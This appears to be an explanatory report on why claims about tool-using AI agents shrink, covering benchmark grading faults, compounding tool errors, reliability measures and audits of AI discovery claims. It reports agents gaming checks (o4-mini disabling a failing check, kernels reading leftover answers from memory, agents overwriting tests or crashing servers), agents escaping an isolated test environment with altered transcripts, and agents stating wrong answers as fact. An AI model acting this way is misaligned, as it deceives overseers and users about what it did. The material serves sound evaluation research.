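A grader can also be too lenient. In CAISI's logs, OpenAI's o4-mini had to fix a program that stopped because an internal check failed. It disabled the check, and the tests passed. Even a patch that fixes the bug may be unusable for other reasons. METR (2026) had software maintainers review patches that had passed SWE-bench Verified's tests, and concluded that many would not be merged. This standard is stricter than correctness, since maintainers also judge things such as style.

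Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, checked ten popular agent benchmarks. In seven, the grading could be wrong about whether the agent had completed the task, and in seven, an agent could pass without the intended ability or fail despite having it. These are some of the errors they measured:

| Benchmark | Fault | Error in score |
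|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, airline tasks | An agent that does nothing passes all the tasks designed to be impossible | +38 points |
| SWE-Lancer | An agent can overwrite the tests | Up to 100% with nothing solved |
| KernelBench | The tests vary the numbers but not the shape or layout of the data | +31 points |
| WebArena | The grader ignores irrelevant text and accepts some empty answers | +1.4 to +5.2 points |
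| OSWorld, browser tasks | Websites changed after the benchmark's release | −28 points |

The do-nothing agent beat an agent built on GPT-4o, which solved 35% of the airline tasks. That reflects badly on the benchmark, but published τ-bench scores aren't necessarily 38 points too high, because an agent that recognises an impossible request and declines it deserves credit. Similarly, the SWE-Lancer figure shows only what a cheating agent could score. The KernelBench and OSWorld figures are better evidence of actual errors because they come from the output of real systems.

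Faulty grading can also understate a system's ability, as the OSWorld error shows. Thirteen of OSWorld's 46 browser tasks had stopped working because the grader looked for page elements that no longer existed.

Zhu and colleagues also helped repair CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can exploit known security flaws in web applications. In one kind of attack, the agent gets a database to run a SLEEP command, which makes it pause. The grader only checked whether the word SLEEP appeared in the database's log, so an agent could pass by putting the word anywhere in a request. This fault had inflated performance by 32.5 percentage points. In its own version of CVE-Bench, CAISI found that agents could succeed by flooding the target server with data until it crashed, without exploiting the intended flaw. Such successes appeared in 4.8% of the logs.

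### Sakana's AI CUDA Engineer

An agent that improves its work by trial and error will tend to find any fault in its grader. Sakana AI learned this when it released the AI CUDA Engineer in February 2025. *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) presented it as the first comprehensive agentic system for writing and optimising CUDA kernels, small programs that run directly on Nvidia's chips. Language models translated operations from PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library, into kernels. A test program compared each kernel's output with PyTorch's and timed it, and the system kept refining the promising ones. Sakana claimed speed-ups "as high as 10—100x" over PyTorch, according to the AI research newsletter Import AI (2025).

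Other programmers soon tried the kernels. One found that Sakana's code ran three times slower than the ordinary version, and Lucas Beyer of OpenAI identified a subtle error in it, according to Kowatek's *Sakana walks back claims that its AI can dramatically speed up model training*.

The test program also had a fault. Zhu and colleagues explain that it left the correct answers in the chip's memory, where a kernel could read them by reaching outside its own area. Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1*, from the Stanford group behind the benchmark, describes a related trick in which the kernel does nothing. The test program runs PyTorch's version and then releases the memory that holds the result. If the new kernel receives the same memory for its output, the correct answer is already there. The kernel then passes the check, and it appears extremely fast because it did no work.

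A search for the fastest kernel is likely to select such accidents, even without any intent to cheat. Suppose one candidate in 200 happens to exploit the fault. A system that tries 500 candidates has a 92% chance of producing at least one that does, and that one will probably have the best time.

Sakana admitted the fault within days. In a statement that *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* reprints, the company said its system had found a memory exploit that let it avoid the correctness check "in a number of cases", as well as other exploits in the benchmark's tasks. Sakana apologized to readers for its oversight and said it had strengthened its test program and would revise the paper. It later released robust-kbench, a benchmark designed to close such loopholes.

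Part of the result survived the correction, since only some of the kernels were bogus. But the largest speed-ups, which made the headline, were the most suspect. The 31-point error that Zhu and colleagues reported for KernelBench comes from these published kernels, so the share that Sakana counted as correct was also far too high. KernelBench's developers have since made their tests more robust and published guidance on checking whether a claimed speed-up is plausible.

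### Closing the leaks

Blocking websites is easy but incomplete, because copies of a benchmark keep turning up elsewhere. Restricting an agent to approved sources can also fail. Wang and colleagues tested Valyu Deep Research, an agent that seems to search curated sources such as the medical database PubMed, and found no leaked answers on 100 MedQA questions. The leak rate was 78% on PubMedQA, whose questions come from PubMed articles.

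Fresh questions address memorisation more directly. *SWE-rebench* (2025) describes an automated system that keeps collecting new programming tasks from public projects. LiveBrowseComp, a test for search agents, uses only obscure facts from the last 90 days. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, every model scored below 2% without search. People found the test about as hard as BrowseComp, an older one, but the models did worse on it and their ranking changed.

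Scores can also drop on newer questions for reasons other than memorisation. In *Test of Time*, Zhang, Dev and colleagues wrote two kinds of question from the same source material and found very different patterns before and after the models' training cutoffs. The comparison with people makes the LiveBrowseComp result more convincing, because it suggests the new questions are not simply harder.

Log review can catch tricks that blocking misses. CAISI gives a language model a list of known tricks for each benchmark, has it search the logs, and then has people check the successful cases it flags. This method works only if the logs have not been altered. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Angulo and colleagues note that the transcripts of those runs had been altered, so they recommend separate monitoring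 of the environment's boundary. Accounts differ on whether the agents reached an answer key or were targeting the scoring system.

A benchmark's developers can't certify in advance that an agent won't find the answers, because that depends on the tools and network access in each run. Whoever publishes the score has to report those conditions, and few do. Angulo and colleagues had two outside readers examine system cards, benchmark papers and evaluation reports. In 21 of these documents, the tested system could have obtained answers during the run, and only one of the 21 fully described the controls against this. The readers often disagreed about which documents this applied to, so the exact share is uncertain.

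## Chains of tools that break

A system can score well on a benchmark that is free of leaks and correctly graded, yet still be unable to do the tasks reliably. Long tasks are the hardest to repeat successfully. An agent that has to search a database, download the records, run a program on them and report the result can go wrong at any step, and one mistake often spoils the answer.

### How errors compound

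Suppose an agent completes each step with probability *p*, the steps are independent, and any failed step ruins the task. A chain of *n* steps then succeeds with probability

*p*ⁿ

An agent that is 99% reliable at each step finishes 50 steps about 61% of the time. At 95%, it finishes 20 steps only 36% of the time.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearrange the formula to give the length of task that a system completes half the time:

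*n* = ln 0.5 / ln *p*

If each step independently succeeds 99% of the time, a chain of about 69 steps has a 50% chance of finishing without an error. At 99.9%, the chain can be about 693 steps long. This gain of 0.9 percentage points would barely show on a test of single steps, but it makes the feasible task ten times as long.

Agents can also notice failures and fix them. If an agent catches and repairs a fraction *r* of its failed steps, the reliability of each step becomes

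*p* + (1 − *p*)*r*

An agent that is 95% reliable at each step finishes 36% of its 20-step chains. If it repairs 60% of its failures, its reliability per step rises to 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.6 = 0.98, and it finishes 0.98²⁰, or 67%, of its chains, even though its first attempts succeed no more often than before.

### Why real steps are not independent

The formula is only approximate, partly because one mistake makes the next more likely. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words with a number attached to each, then named one word per turn and asked the model to add its number to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had gone wrong in more than half its runs within 15 turns. When they planted wrong totals in the earlier turns, the models made more errors in the later ones. Models that reason at length before answering did not show this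 effect. GPT-5, from August 2025, could carry out more than 2,100 steps in a single turn.

Tasks also differ in difficulty. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* rates agents by their 50% time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that an agent is expected to complete half the time. GPT-5's was about two and a quarter hours. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If every attempt had an even chance of success, it would succeed six times out of six on fewer than 2% of tasks. Agents are therefore more dependable on some tasks than the average suggests, while on others retrying is unlikely to help.

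### Wrong tools and wrong inputs

Agents pick the wrong tool more often when they have more to choose from. In *HumanMCP* (2026), Gemini 2.0 Flash found the right tool 98.4% of the time among 10 tools and 88.2% of the time among 100. At those rates, it would get ten independent calls all right 85% of the time with 10 tools and 28% of the time with 100.

Gemini 2.0 Flash is a small model from early 2025, but Ghoshal, Mittal and colleagues (2026) found in *JTPRO* that frontier models also became less accurate as a collection grew from 300 tools to 1,000. Showing the model just the 20 most relevant tools helped only partly, because some tools are nearly identical. One collection had both `get_all_countries` and `get_countries_list`, and only the second was meant for questions about investing. *Beyond Static Tools* (2026) reports that enlarging a library of scientific tools from 100 to 500 also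 sometimes lowered accuracy.

An agent can also choose the right tool but give it the wrong inputs, as ChemToolAgent did when it put "SMILES:" in front of a structure. Ghoshal and colleagues found that wrong inputs often limited overall success on business tools with complicated settings. They had a model rewrite the instructions and tool descriptions based on past mistakes. This produced 5% to 20% more fully correct calls, in relative terms, than other methods of improving prompts.

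### Services that are missing or have changed

Many published tools don't run at all. For *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, Afsar (2026) drew 400 servers (programs that each offer one or more tools) at random in August 2026 from the official registry of the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools. Afsar tried once to connect to each server, and only 195 (48.8%) completed the connection. Another 150 never started, and 53 needed credentials that Afsar did not supply. The working servers offered 2,766 tools, and none had an invalid input format, so wrong inputs probably result more from unclear descriptions than from invalid formats.

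The 48.8% is a lower bound, since some servers might have started on a second try. It covers only one type of server, which makes up less than a third of the registry. It also doesn't measure how often an agent would meet a dead server in use, because a developer would normally discard the server first. But benchmarks don't measure this problem either, because they rely on servers that someone has already got working.

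A working tool can break when its provider changes the interface or limits the number of requests. Dang, Dao and Jiang (2026), in *Open, Reliable, and Collective*, argue that researchers pay too little attention to whether tools themselves are correct and stable. They replaced a 13-tool collection with a maintained one of 42 tools. In one scaffold, GPT-5-mini averaged 73.5% without tools, 74.2% with the old collection and 78.1% with the new one. The new collection also covers more kinds of task, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from reliability.

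### Errors that announce themselves and errors that don't

An agent can't repair a failure it hasn't noticed, so *r* can't be higher than the share of failures it detects. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, measured that share by sabotaging one tool call per run so that it returned either an explicit error or a plausible but wrong value. The six models, all from 2025 or slightly earlier, treated 91.3% of the explicit errors as problems but only 58.8% of the wrong values. They also reported problems in 26.8% of comparable cases where the call had succeeded, so some of the 58.8% may be false alarms that coincided with a real fault.

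In the 20-step example, an agent that repaired every failure it noticed would finish about 92% of its chains if all the failures were explicit and 66% if all were quiet. Asking two of the models to check every result made no measurable difference.

Explicit errors did less damage than one might expect. Even without faults, two runs of the same task ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time, because models vary from run to run. Only losing a tool clearly did harm, cutting that figure to 39.9%. A timeout or a renamed input made little difference. A wrong value also seldom changed the final state, but that is less reassuring because an agent can leave a database untouched and still tell its user something false.

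Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, checked the final answers. They ran four models on tasks with deliberate faults, 2,100 runs in all:

| Model | Correct | Wrong answer stated as fact | Admitted failure or gave no answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (2024) | 18.9% | 25.9% | 55.2% |
| Llama-3.1-70B (2024) | 33.0% | 18.7% | 48.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (2025) | 62.9% | 19.0% | 18.1% |
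| DeepSeek-V4 (2026) | 67.6% | 5.5% | 26.9% |

The newer models recovered far more often, though some of the older models' failures may have been on tasks they couldn't have done anyway. Claude Haiku 4.5 was still about as likely as the 2024 models to state a wrong answer as fact.

The kind of fault also mattered. When a tool returned only part of the data, 38.3% of runs ended in a confident wrong answer, compared with 15.3% when the system denied access to a file. One agent reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of $48,750 because it had received only half of the rows. Kaynar and colleagues call this fabrication, although the agent added up its rows correctly and its mistake was to assume they were complete.

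Kaynar and colleagues then added a monitor, in which a stronger model looks for problems and a program checks the final answer against the tools' outputs. Correct answers rose from 45.6% to 56.3%, and confident wrong answers fell from 17.3% to 10.8%. The program can catch an invented number, but it can't detect that half of the rows are missing if the total matches the rows that arrived.

### Records that need interpreting

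In biology, an agent can download every record without an error and still build the wrong dataset. A virus database may hold both partial and complete genomes, or store the same fact in different fields, and experts know conventions that the files don't record. In an essay for Anthropic, Luebbert describes how a research team gave agents from several developers 120 requests for viral sequences. Average accuracy ranged from 16.9% to 91.3%, and newer models did much better.

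One request for Ebola sequences from the 2014 West African epidemic should have returned 266 sequences. Claude Sonnet 4, a model from May 2025, returned 106, 15 and 5 in three runs of the same prompt. The team used each set to estimate when the outbreak's viruses last shared an ancestor. A hand-picked set gave January 2014, in line with earlier studies. One of Sonnet's sets gave 1922, which any virologist would reject. The set of 106 gave April 2014, which looks reasonable but is wrong because the agent missed the sequences from Guinea.

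The team also built gget virus, a tool that replaces the long chain of searches, downloads and filters with one reliable step that follows fixed rules. With it, every agent scored above 90%, GPT-5.5 reached 99.7%, and most of the variation between runs disappeared. The team designed both the tool and the test, so the gain may be smaller on other databases. Luebbert expects that future agents may manage without such a tool, but argues that using one would still be cheaper and easier to audit.

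### From single steps to whole experiments

Research projects chain many steps together. *EXP-Bench* (Kon, Ding and colleagues, 2026) turns 51 published AI papers into 461 tasks. An agent gets a research question, an outline of the method and incomplete code, and has to design the experiment, write and run the code, and draw a conclusion. Agents scored 20% to 35% on individual aspects such as design or coding, but the best agent got every part right, with running code, in only 0.5% of experiments.

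That agent used o3-mini, a model from January 2025. It got everything right on 0.5% of the 420 tasks on which Kon and colleagues ran its code, or about two tasks. It met 18.4% of the design criteria, 20.3% of the coding criteria and 21.0% of the conclusion criteria, and its code ran 15.0% of the time. If these were independent success rates, it would get everything right about 0.1% of the time. The actual rate is several times higher, probably because the agent did well on every part of a few easy tasks.

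The agents had at most 40 minutes per task, and the graders compared their work with the published experiment, so a sensible alternative design could lose marks. The 0.5% figure is also out of date. By summer 2026, agents could do nearly all the engineering in a real project, as the test on two unpublished research questions showed.

In *ResearchGym* (February 2026), Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan took five award-winning papers from 2025, removed each paper's new method and asked an agent running GPT-5 to beat the older methods that remained. The agent had three runs at each paper. It beat the older methods in one of the 15 runs and completed an average of 26.5% of the sub-tasks.

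The one success was on a method for explaining a model's predictions about data that change over time. The agent scored 0.589 on one main measure, against 0.463 for the published solution, but at most 0.525 on the other, against 0.602. Averaging the ratios of the agent's scores to the published ones puts the agent about 7% ahead. Its three runs averaged only 0.329 on the first measure, so the two weaker runs must have averaged about 0.20.

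About 85% of the agent's tool calls succeeded. If every failed call had ended the run, the agent would have completed 20 calls only 4% of the time, so it must have recovered from most visible errors. Failures that produced no visible error did more damage. In another run, Claude Code with Opus 4.5 checked a training log at least six times after the log had stopped updating. It noticed that the timestamp was stuck, decided that the computer might be delaying the output, and kept waiting for a program that had crashed.

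### Best runs and average runs

In *ResearchGym*, the GPT-5 agent's average score was 39% of the published solutions' scores, or 76% when only the best of three runs on each task was counted. The best score rises with the number of attempts even if the agent doesn't improve, while the average only becomes more precise.

A demonstration normally shows one successful run, so it is evidence of what the agent can do at its best. A viewer who doesn't know the number of attempts can't tell an agent that nearly always succeeds from one that succeeded once in fifteen tries.

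*The Evaluation Context Protocol (ECP)* (2026) puts an agent's chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts at 97%, and its chance of succeeding all three times at about 34%. These figures match what independent attempts would give at a 70% success rate. The gap is narrower when an agent is dependable on some tasks and hopeless on others. With METR's pattern for GPT-5, the agent would solve about two thirds of the tasks at least once and about a third every time, however many attempts it made.

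Judging a system by its best run is fair if the user can tell which run that is. *ResearchGym* supplies a program that scores each attempt, so a laboratory could pay for three runs and keep the best. A virologist who receives three different sets of Ebola sequences has no such program and would have to search by hand to find out which set was right.

### How much recovery has improved

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models, from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, five times on each task. In repeat tests with tools that failed at random 20% of the time, most models did nearly as well as with working tools. This fits Kraishan's finding that agents handle explicit errors well, since the faults included failed connections and authentication errors, which usually produce an error message.

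Rabanser and colleagues nevertheless found only small gains in overall reliability over 24 months of releases, and low consistency between runs even in the newest models. Their consistency score for a task is

(2*q* − 1)²

where *q* is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that always fails gets a perfect 1, and one that succeeds half the time gets 0. A new model that starts to solve a previously impossible task some of the time therefore becomes less consistent by this measure, although it is more useful. The score is a good guide to how predictable an agent is, but it can hide progress.

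METR's time horizons show that progress clearly. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists both the 50% horizon and the 80% horizon, the length of task at which an agent should succeed four times out of five:

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 80% horizon if failures came at a constant rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 4.9 hours | 49 minutes | 95 minutes |
| GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 5.9 hours | 66 minutes | 114 minutes |
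| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 12.0 hours | 70 minutes | 232 minutes |

GPT-5's 50% horizon was about two and a quarter hours in August 2025, so the horizon grew roughly fivefold in six months. An agent could hardly finish tasks that take a person half a day without recovering from many of its own errors. The newest models may have much longer horizons still, but METR considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

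The last column applies the compounding formula. If an agent had the same chance of failing in every hour's worth of work, its 80% horizon would be ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or about 32%, of its 50% horizon. The measured 80% horizons are much shorter. The estimates are uncertain (Opus 4.6's 50% horizon could be anywhere from 5 to 61 hours), and the curve that METR fits affects them. But the pattern makes sense if agents find some short tasks hard for reasons unrelated to length. By these estimates, Opus 4.6 could finish half of the tasks that take a person 12 hours but would fail one in five of those that take 70 minutes.

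## How often claims shrink, and which kinds hold up

A-Lab's new materials, Sakana's fast kernels and OpenAI's solutions to Erdős problems all turned out to be less than first announced. These famous cases can't show how often such claims shrink, because people know about them through the disputes that followed, and a search for disputes misses any claim that nobody challenged.

### The missing denominator

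Suppose critics re-examined 20 well-known claims and found that 12 of them, or 60%, shrank. If companies and universities made 200 comparable claims in total over the same period, nobody has checked the other 180. The share of all 200 that would shrink under the same scrutiny could be anywhere from 6%, if all 180 held up, to 96%, if none did.

Real figures are hard to get, partly because it isn't clear what to count as a claim. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), OpenAI sorted its October release into 372 groups. The release could count as one claim, 372 or 722. If three of the proofs are wrong, the claim has shrunk under the first count, but fewer than 1% of the claims have under the other two.

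*The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026), a survey of claims that AI has solved open mathematical problems, warns that its sample is not a definitive count. Of the 50 records it examines more closely, 14 concern Erdős problems. That number may reflect the influence of the website that tracks those problems as much as where AI does best.

### Audits that begin with a list

Measuring reliably how often claims shrink requires a list of claims made before anyone knows which will hold up. Claims made without AI often shrink too. When psychologists and economists ran large replication projects in their own fields, they reproduced 36% of the results they tested in psychology and 61% in experimental economics, according to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026).

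The closest equivalent for AI is OpenAI's October release, because the company published a whole batch of results and said roughly how many problems it had tried. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) reviewed the release four days later in *On mass-produced math*. By then, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, so at most 17 of the 372 results, or under 5%, had needed correction. This rate will probably rise, because four days is a short time to check hundreds of research papers. For 42% of the results, there was also a complete proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, but nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

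OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 problems, so the 372 results in the same release amount to a success rate of about 9%. OpenAI says only 63% of the 372 were full solutions, which lowers the rate to about 6%. Solving more than 200 open problems is still extraordinary, but a mathematician estimating the chance that the model will solve a particular problem should start from 6%.

Other audits check whether results are new. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a review of AI in formal mathematics, sorts the AI work on Erdős problems by how much people contributed and what the literature already contained. It counts 57 cases in which AI worked essentially alone and nobody has found comparable literature, and 24 in which comparable literature turned up later. About 30% of the 81 results that looked new at first therefore had a precedent. The inclusion rule is clear, but "comparable" doesn't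 mean identical, and further searching can only raise that share.

The share of claims that shrink is higher before anyone has searched the literature. When Google's system went through 700 supposedly open Erdős problems, eight of the 13 it settled already had published solutions. *Mathematical Discovery in the Wild* (2026) describes a similar project on Banach spaces, a branch of analysis. It lists 126 candidate full solutions, 140 questions that the literature had already answered and 116 whose answers the literature implied. The project announced none of these 382 results as discoveries, and the paper describes even the 126 full solutions as candidates for inspection. If the project had announced them all as discoveries, two thirds of the claims would have failed on novelty.

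Research ideas in other fields may fare about the same. *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?* (2026) reports a hand audit of 45 of 400 AI-generated ideas that were later realized. One annotator compared each idea with 20 abstracts and judged 28 of the 45 new. The sample deliberately included ideas flagged by automatic checks. After correcting for this, the study estimates that 60% of the 400 were new. The true share may be lower, because 20 abstracts are a small part of any literature.

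An audit can also check whether evidence supports each statement in a paper. In *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* (2026), the developers of a system called XCIENTIST could not verify 7.2% of the records they checked from their own system, compared with 41.8% to 58.6% from its rivals. The developers have an obvious interest in this comparison. An unverified statement is also not necessarily false, and when they looked longer at 26 of XCIENTIST's unverified records, they found support for 22.

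*Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) cites another test, SciIntegrity-Bench, in which 34.2% of 231 runs failed or produced flawed work. The test's designers put the agents in situations that tempted them to cut corners, so the figure doesn't apply to ordinary research.

None of these audits re-examines every publicized claim about tool-using AI by the same standard. To do that, auditors would have to choose the list in advance, for example every announcement from ten companies over six months, and record the exact claims in each. They would also have to follow those claims for years, since A-Lab's correction took more than two.

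In a growing number of tests, the problems are chosen before any system tries them. For *First Proof Second Batch* (2026), mathematicians set ten problems, and two or three independent referees graded each of the 39 solutions from four AI systems. Seven of the ten problems were solved by at least one system. That is a fair measure of what the four could do between them, but it counts the best of up to four attempts at each problem, so a single system may have solved considerably fewer.

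### Why the best result is usually too good

Headline results tend to shrink even when everyone is honest. Suppose a developer builds five equally good versions of an agent, and each version's score is its true ability plus random noise that follows a bell curve. On average, the best of the five scores will be about 1.16 standard deviations above the mean.

If five versions all have a true ability of 50% and the noise has a standard deviation of 2.5 points, the best one will score about 52.9% on average. The developer may then announce a gain of nearly three points from a design that adds nothing, and anyone who tests the winner again should expect about 50%. The expected excess grows to 1.54 standard deviations with ten versions and about 2.5 standard deviations with a hundred. Gideoni and colleagues saw this happen when their automatic search picked scaffolds that had been lucky on the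 practice questions. Developers can correct for this by testing the winner once more on fresh questions and reporting that score.

A reader who sees only the announcement can still make a rough correction:

estimate = *m* + [*t*² / (*t*² + *s*²)] (*y* − *m*)

Here *y* is the announced gain, *m* is the average true gain among comparable claims, *t* is the standard deviation of those true gains, and *s* is the standard deviation of the error in measuring one of them. If comparable tools add 5 points on average, *t* and *s* are both 5, and a company announces a gain of 20, then

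5 + [25 / (25 + 25)] × (20 − 5) = 12.5

The best estimate of the true gain is 12.5 points. The announced result gets half the weight in this estimate because, with these numbers, chance contributes as much as real improvement to an unusually large result.

The correction depends heavily on how good the measurement was. If *s* were 1 instead of 5, the estimate would be 19.4, barely below the headline figure. If *s* were 10, the estimate would be 8.

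The formula has two weaknesses. First, *m* and *t* have to come from the whole set of comparable claims, including the dull ones that nobody publicized, so the missing denominator is a problem here too. Second, it assumes that true gains follow a bell curve. In a field where most ideas add nothing and a few add a great deal, the formula would shrink a real breakthrough far too much.

Selection has a similar effect on claims of novelty, although neither calculation applies to them directly, because an earlier paper either exists or doesn't. If a team generates hundreds of ideas and announces those for which it found no precedent, its announcements will include every idea whose precedent the search missed.

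### Which premise gave way

The table compares each claim, as its developers or the press first presented it, with what remained after re-examination. "Failed" means the main part of the claim did not hold up, "narrowed" means a smaller version did, and "disputed" means informed people still disagree or there is too little evidence to decide. A dash means the claim did not depend on that premise or nobody has tested it properly.

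| Claim | Tools caused the gain | Result is new | System did the work | Score is valid | Performance repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChemCrow | Narrowed | – | Held | Narrowed | – |
| Coscientist | Narrowed | – | Held | – | – |
| Opus 4.6 with a water-chemistry simulator | Held | – | – | – | – |
| DeepEyesV2 and Thyme, image tools | Narrowed | – | – | – | – |
| ShinkaEvolve, evolutionary search | Disputed | – | – | – | – |
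| A-Lab, 41 materials | – | Failed | Disputed | Narrowed | – |
| GNoME, 380,000 crystals | – | Disputed | – | – | – |
| MatterGen, showcase compound | – | Disputed | Disputed | – | – |
| AI co-scientist, phage tails | – | Narrowed | Narrowed | – | – |
| AI co-scientist, drug candidates | – | Narrowed | – | – | – |
| GPT-5, ten Erdős problems | – | Failed | – | – | – |
| Claude, ART gene system | – | Disputed | Narrowed | – | – |
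| The AI Scientist, 2024 version | – | Narrowed | Narrowed | Narrowed | Narrowed |
| The AI Scientist, workshop paper | – | – | Narrowed | Held | Narrowed |
| AI CUDA Engineer | – | – | – | Narrowed | – |
| Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro | – | – | – | Narrowed | – |
| Claude, Riemann hypothesis | – | Held | Held | – | – |
| Claude, elliptic-curve seeds | – | Held | Held | – | – |
| Claude, protein binders | Disputed | – | Held | Held | Held |

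Novelty was the most common problem, with only two of ten entries marked "held". No entry in the "did the work" column failed outright. The systems usually did something real, but people overstated how new it was or how much the system had done alone. Repeatability has only three entries, although it matters most to anyone who wants to use these systems.

When a claim fails, another claim about the same work is often sound. GPT-5's work on the Erdős problems has held up when described as a literature search. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), which appeared the month after the episode, adds that Bloom's site still listed 685 of 1,105 problems as open and that mathematicians had wasted effort on some that had been solved long before.

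### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge had found it with Claude. The proof consists of about 17 million lines of Lean, far more than any referee could read. A day later, Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct after checking four things:

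1. The formal statement really is the Riemann hypothesis. It was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, where experts had vetted it.
2. The code compiles without errors. Dozens of people ran it and got the same output.
3. The code proves that exact statement and not a similar-looking one. Two independent comparison tools confirmed this.
4. Each step is valid. Several independent checking programs accepted the proof, and two of these come with a mathematical proof that they cannot accept a false one.

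The checkers worked from an export of the proof that could not run any code. This closed the kind of loophole that Sakana's kernels had exploited.

*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) describes a separate check at the University of Waterloo that found no errors in the 175,187 files. On 25 November, a group at Anthropic posted a rewritten version of about 76,000 lines, which also passed.

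Understanding the proof is taking longer. Rubinstein has been writing a guide in the style of ordinary number theory, with help from three AI systems. The second draft is 265 pages long and relies on thirteen intermediate statements that it does not prove, although the Lean version proves everything. The hypothesis is proved, but the checks can't show how much of the argument came from Alpöge and how much from Claude.

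### The origin of the elliptic-curve seeds

The second claim was a solution to a historical puzzle. Many secure internet connections rely on a set of elliptic curves that the US standards agency NIST published in 2000. Each curve comes from a 20-byte number called a seed. The National Security Agency supplied the seeds without explanation, so some people suspected that it had chosen them to produce curves it could break. According to one story, an NSA employee made them by scrambling a joke about deserving a raise.

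Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (October 2026) reported that the seeds came from an ordinary random number generator that somebody had initialized with the time on the computer's clock.

Valsorda (2026), in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, confirmed it by writing a separate program that follows the same method. Valsorda had offered a reward for the answer three years earlier. For example, starting the generator at 01:12:04 on 8 August 1997 and trying each group of 20 bytes in turn produces the seed for curve P-521 on the 1,136th try.

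The recipe reproduces several of the published seeds, which cannot be a coincidence. Two years contain about 63 million seconds, and none of the published seeds took more than about 7,000 tries, so the search covers about 4 × 10¹¹ candidates. A 20-byte number has about 1.5 × 10⁴⁸ possible values, so the chance of finding a given seed by accident is less than one in 10³⁶.

The recipe also produces about as many valid seeds that NIST never published, and nobody knows why the NSA skipped them. Valsorda calculates that even if the agency could choose freely among these, it would have had only about 30 bits of freedom, or a billion options. The best-known hypothetical way of rigging the seeds would have needed about 70 bits.

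Credit is less clear than correctness here too. Anthropic's headline names Claude, while Valsorda names ten people at Anthropic as having solved the riddle.

### Claude's protein designs

Checking the third claim required laboratory tests, so it was slower and less final. A binder is a small protein that attaches to a chosen target, which is how many medicines work. Shanehsazzadeh (2026), in *Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude*, reports that two Claude models produced 1,440 designs against 16 targets. One target clumped in the tests and gave no usable readings, so Shanehsazzadeh excluded its 120 designs. Of the remaining 1,320 designs, 354 (27%) bound their target. Counting the excluded designs as failures would lower the rate to about 25%.

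The campaign avoided several faults that weakened earlier claims. Two outside laboratories made the proteins exactly as Claude delivered them, without knowing which model designed each one or how Claude ranked it. Shanehsazzadeh reports every design, including those from failed campaigns, such as the 90 designs for one bacterial protein, none of which bound. Claude's first choices bound 49% of the time, so its ranking was informative.

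Leakage was possible because Anthropic chose targets from Adaptyv's earlier public competitions and benchmarks, according to Adaptyv, one of the two laboratories. Claude had to screen its designs against known proteins and published binders. Anthropic also included two targets from recent competitions so that Claude could not draw on earlier successes, and some designs bound to each of these two.

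Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) compares its setups' success rates of 22.6% to 35.1% with a stated typical rate of 10% to 15%. The typical rate combines results from other people's campaigns, which had different targets and methods, so the comparison can't show what caused the gain.

In *Anthropic has not solved the peptide-binder design problem*, Wilke (2026) credits Claude's success to ESMFold2, a new open program for predicting protein structures. Anthropic had told Claude in the prompt to use it for scoring designs. Wilke relies on an analysis by the protein designer Brandon Frenz, who also estimated that an expert could get similar binders for less than $200 of computing instead of $20,000. Frenz is building a competing design platform, but Shanehsazzadeh's own benchmark also supports crediting ESMFold2. On older designs with known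 results, ESMFold2 picked out the binders better than AlphaFold3, the strongest of the earlier programs.

Horsman (2026), in *Claude Definitely Didn't Solve Protein Design. That's Kind of the Point*, credits Claude with orchestration, meaning it installed, combined and supervised specialist programs that protein designers already use. People supplied much of the know-how in a prompt of about 16,000 words. These objections change who deserves credit for the 354 binders but don't cast doubt on the binders themselves. To show how much Claude and ESMFold2 each contributed, researchers could run Claude with an older scoring program and run ESMFold2 with a simple script in place of Claude.

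The laboratories measured only whether the binders stick to their targets. Nobody has yet shown that they block or activate those targets in a living cell, and no experiment has determined any binder's structure. Anthropic calls a strong binder just the first step towards a drug.

### Better checks or better models

All three claims came with a check that outsiders could run and that gave a fairly clear answer. Anthropic says in its protein announcement that most recent AI discoveries have come in areas where verification is relatively fast. But all three claims also date from the second half of 2026, and most of the claims that shrank are older, so newer models may simply be right more often.

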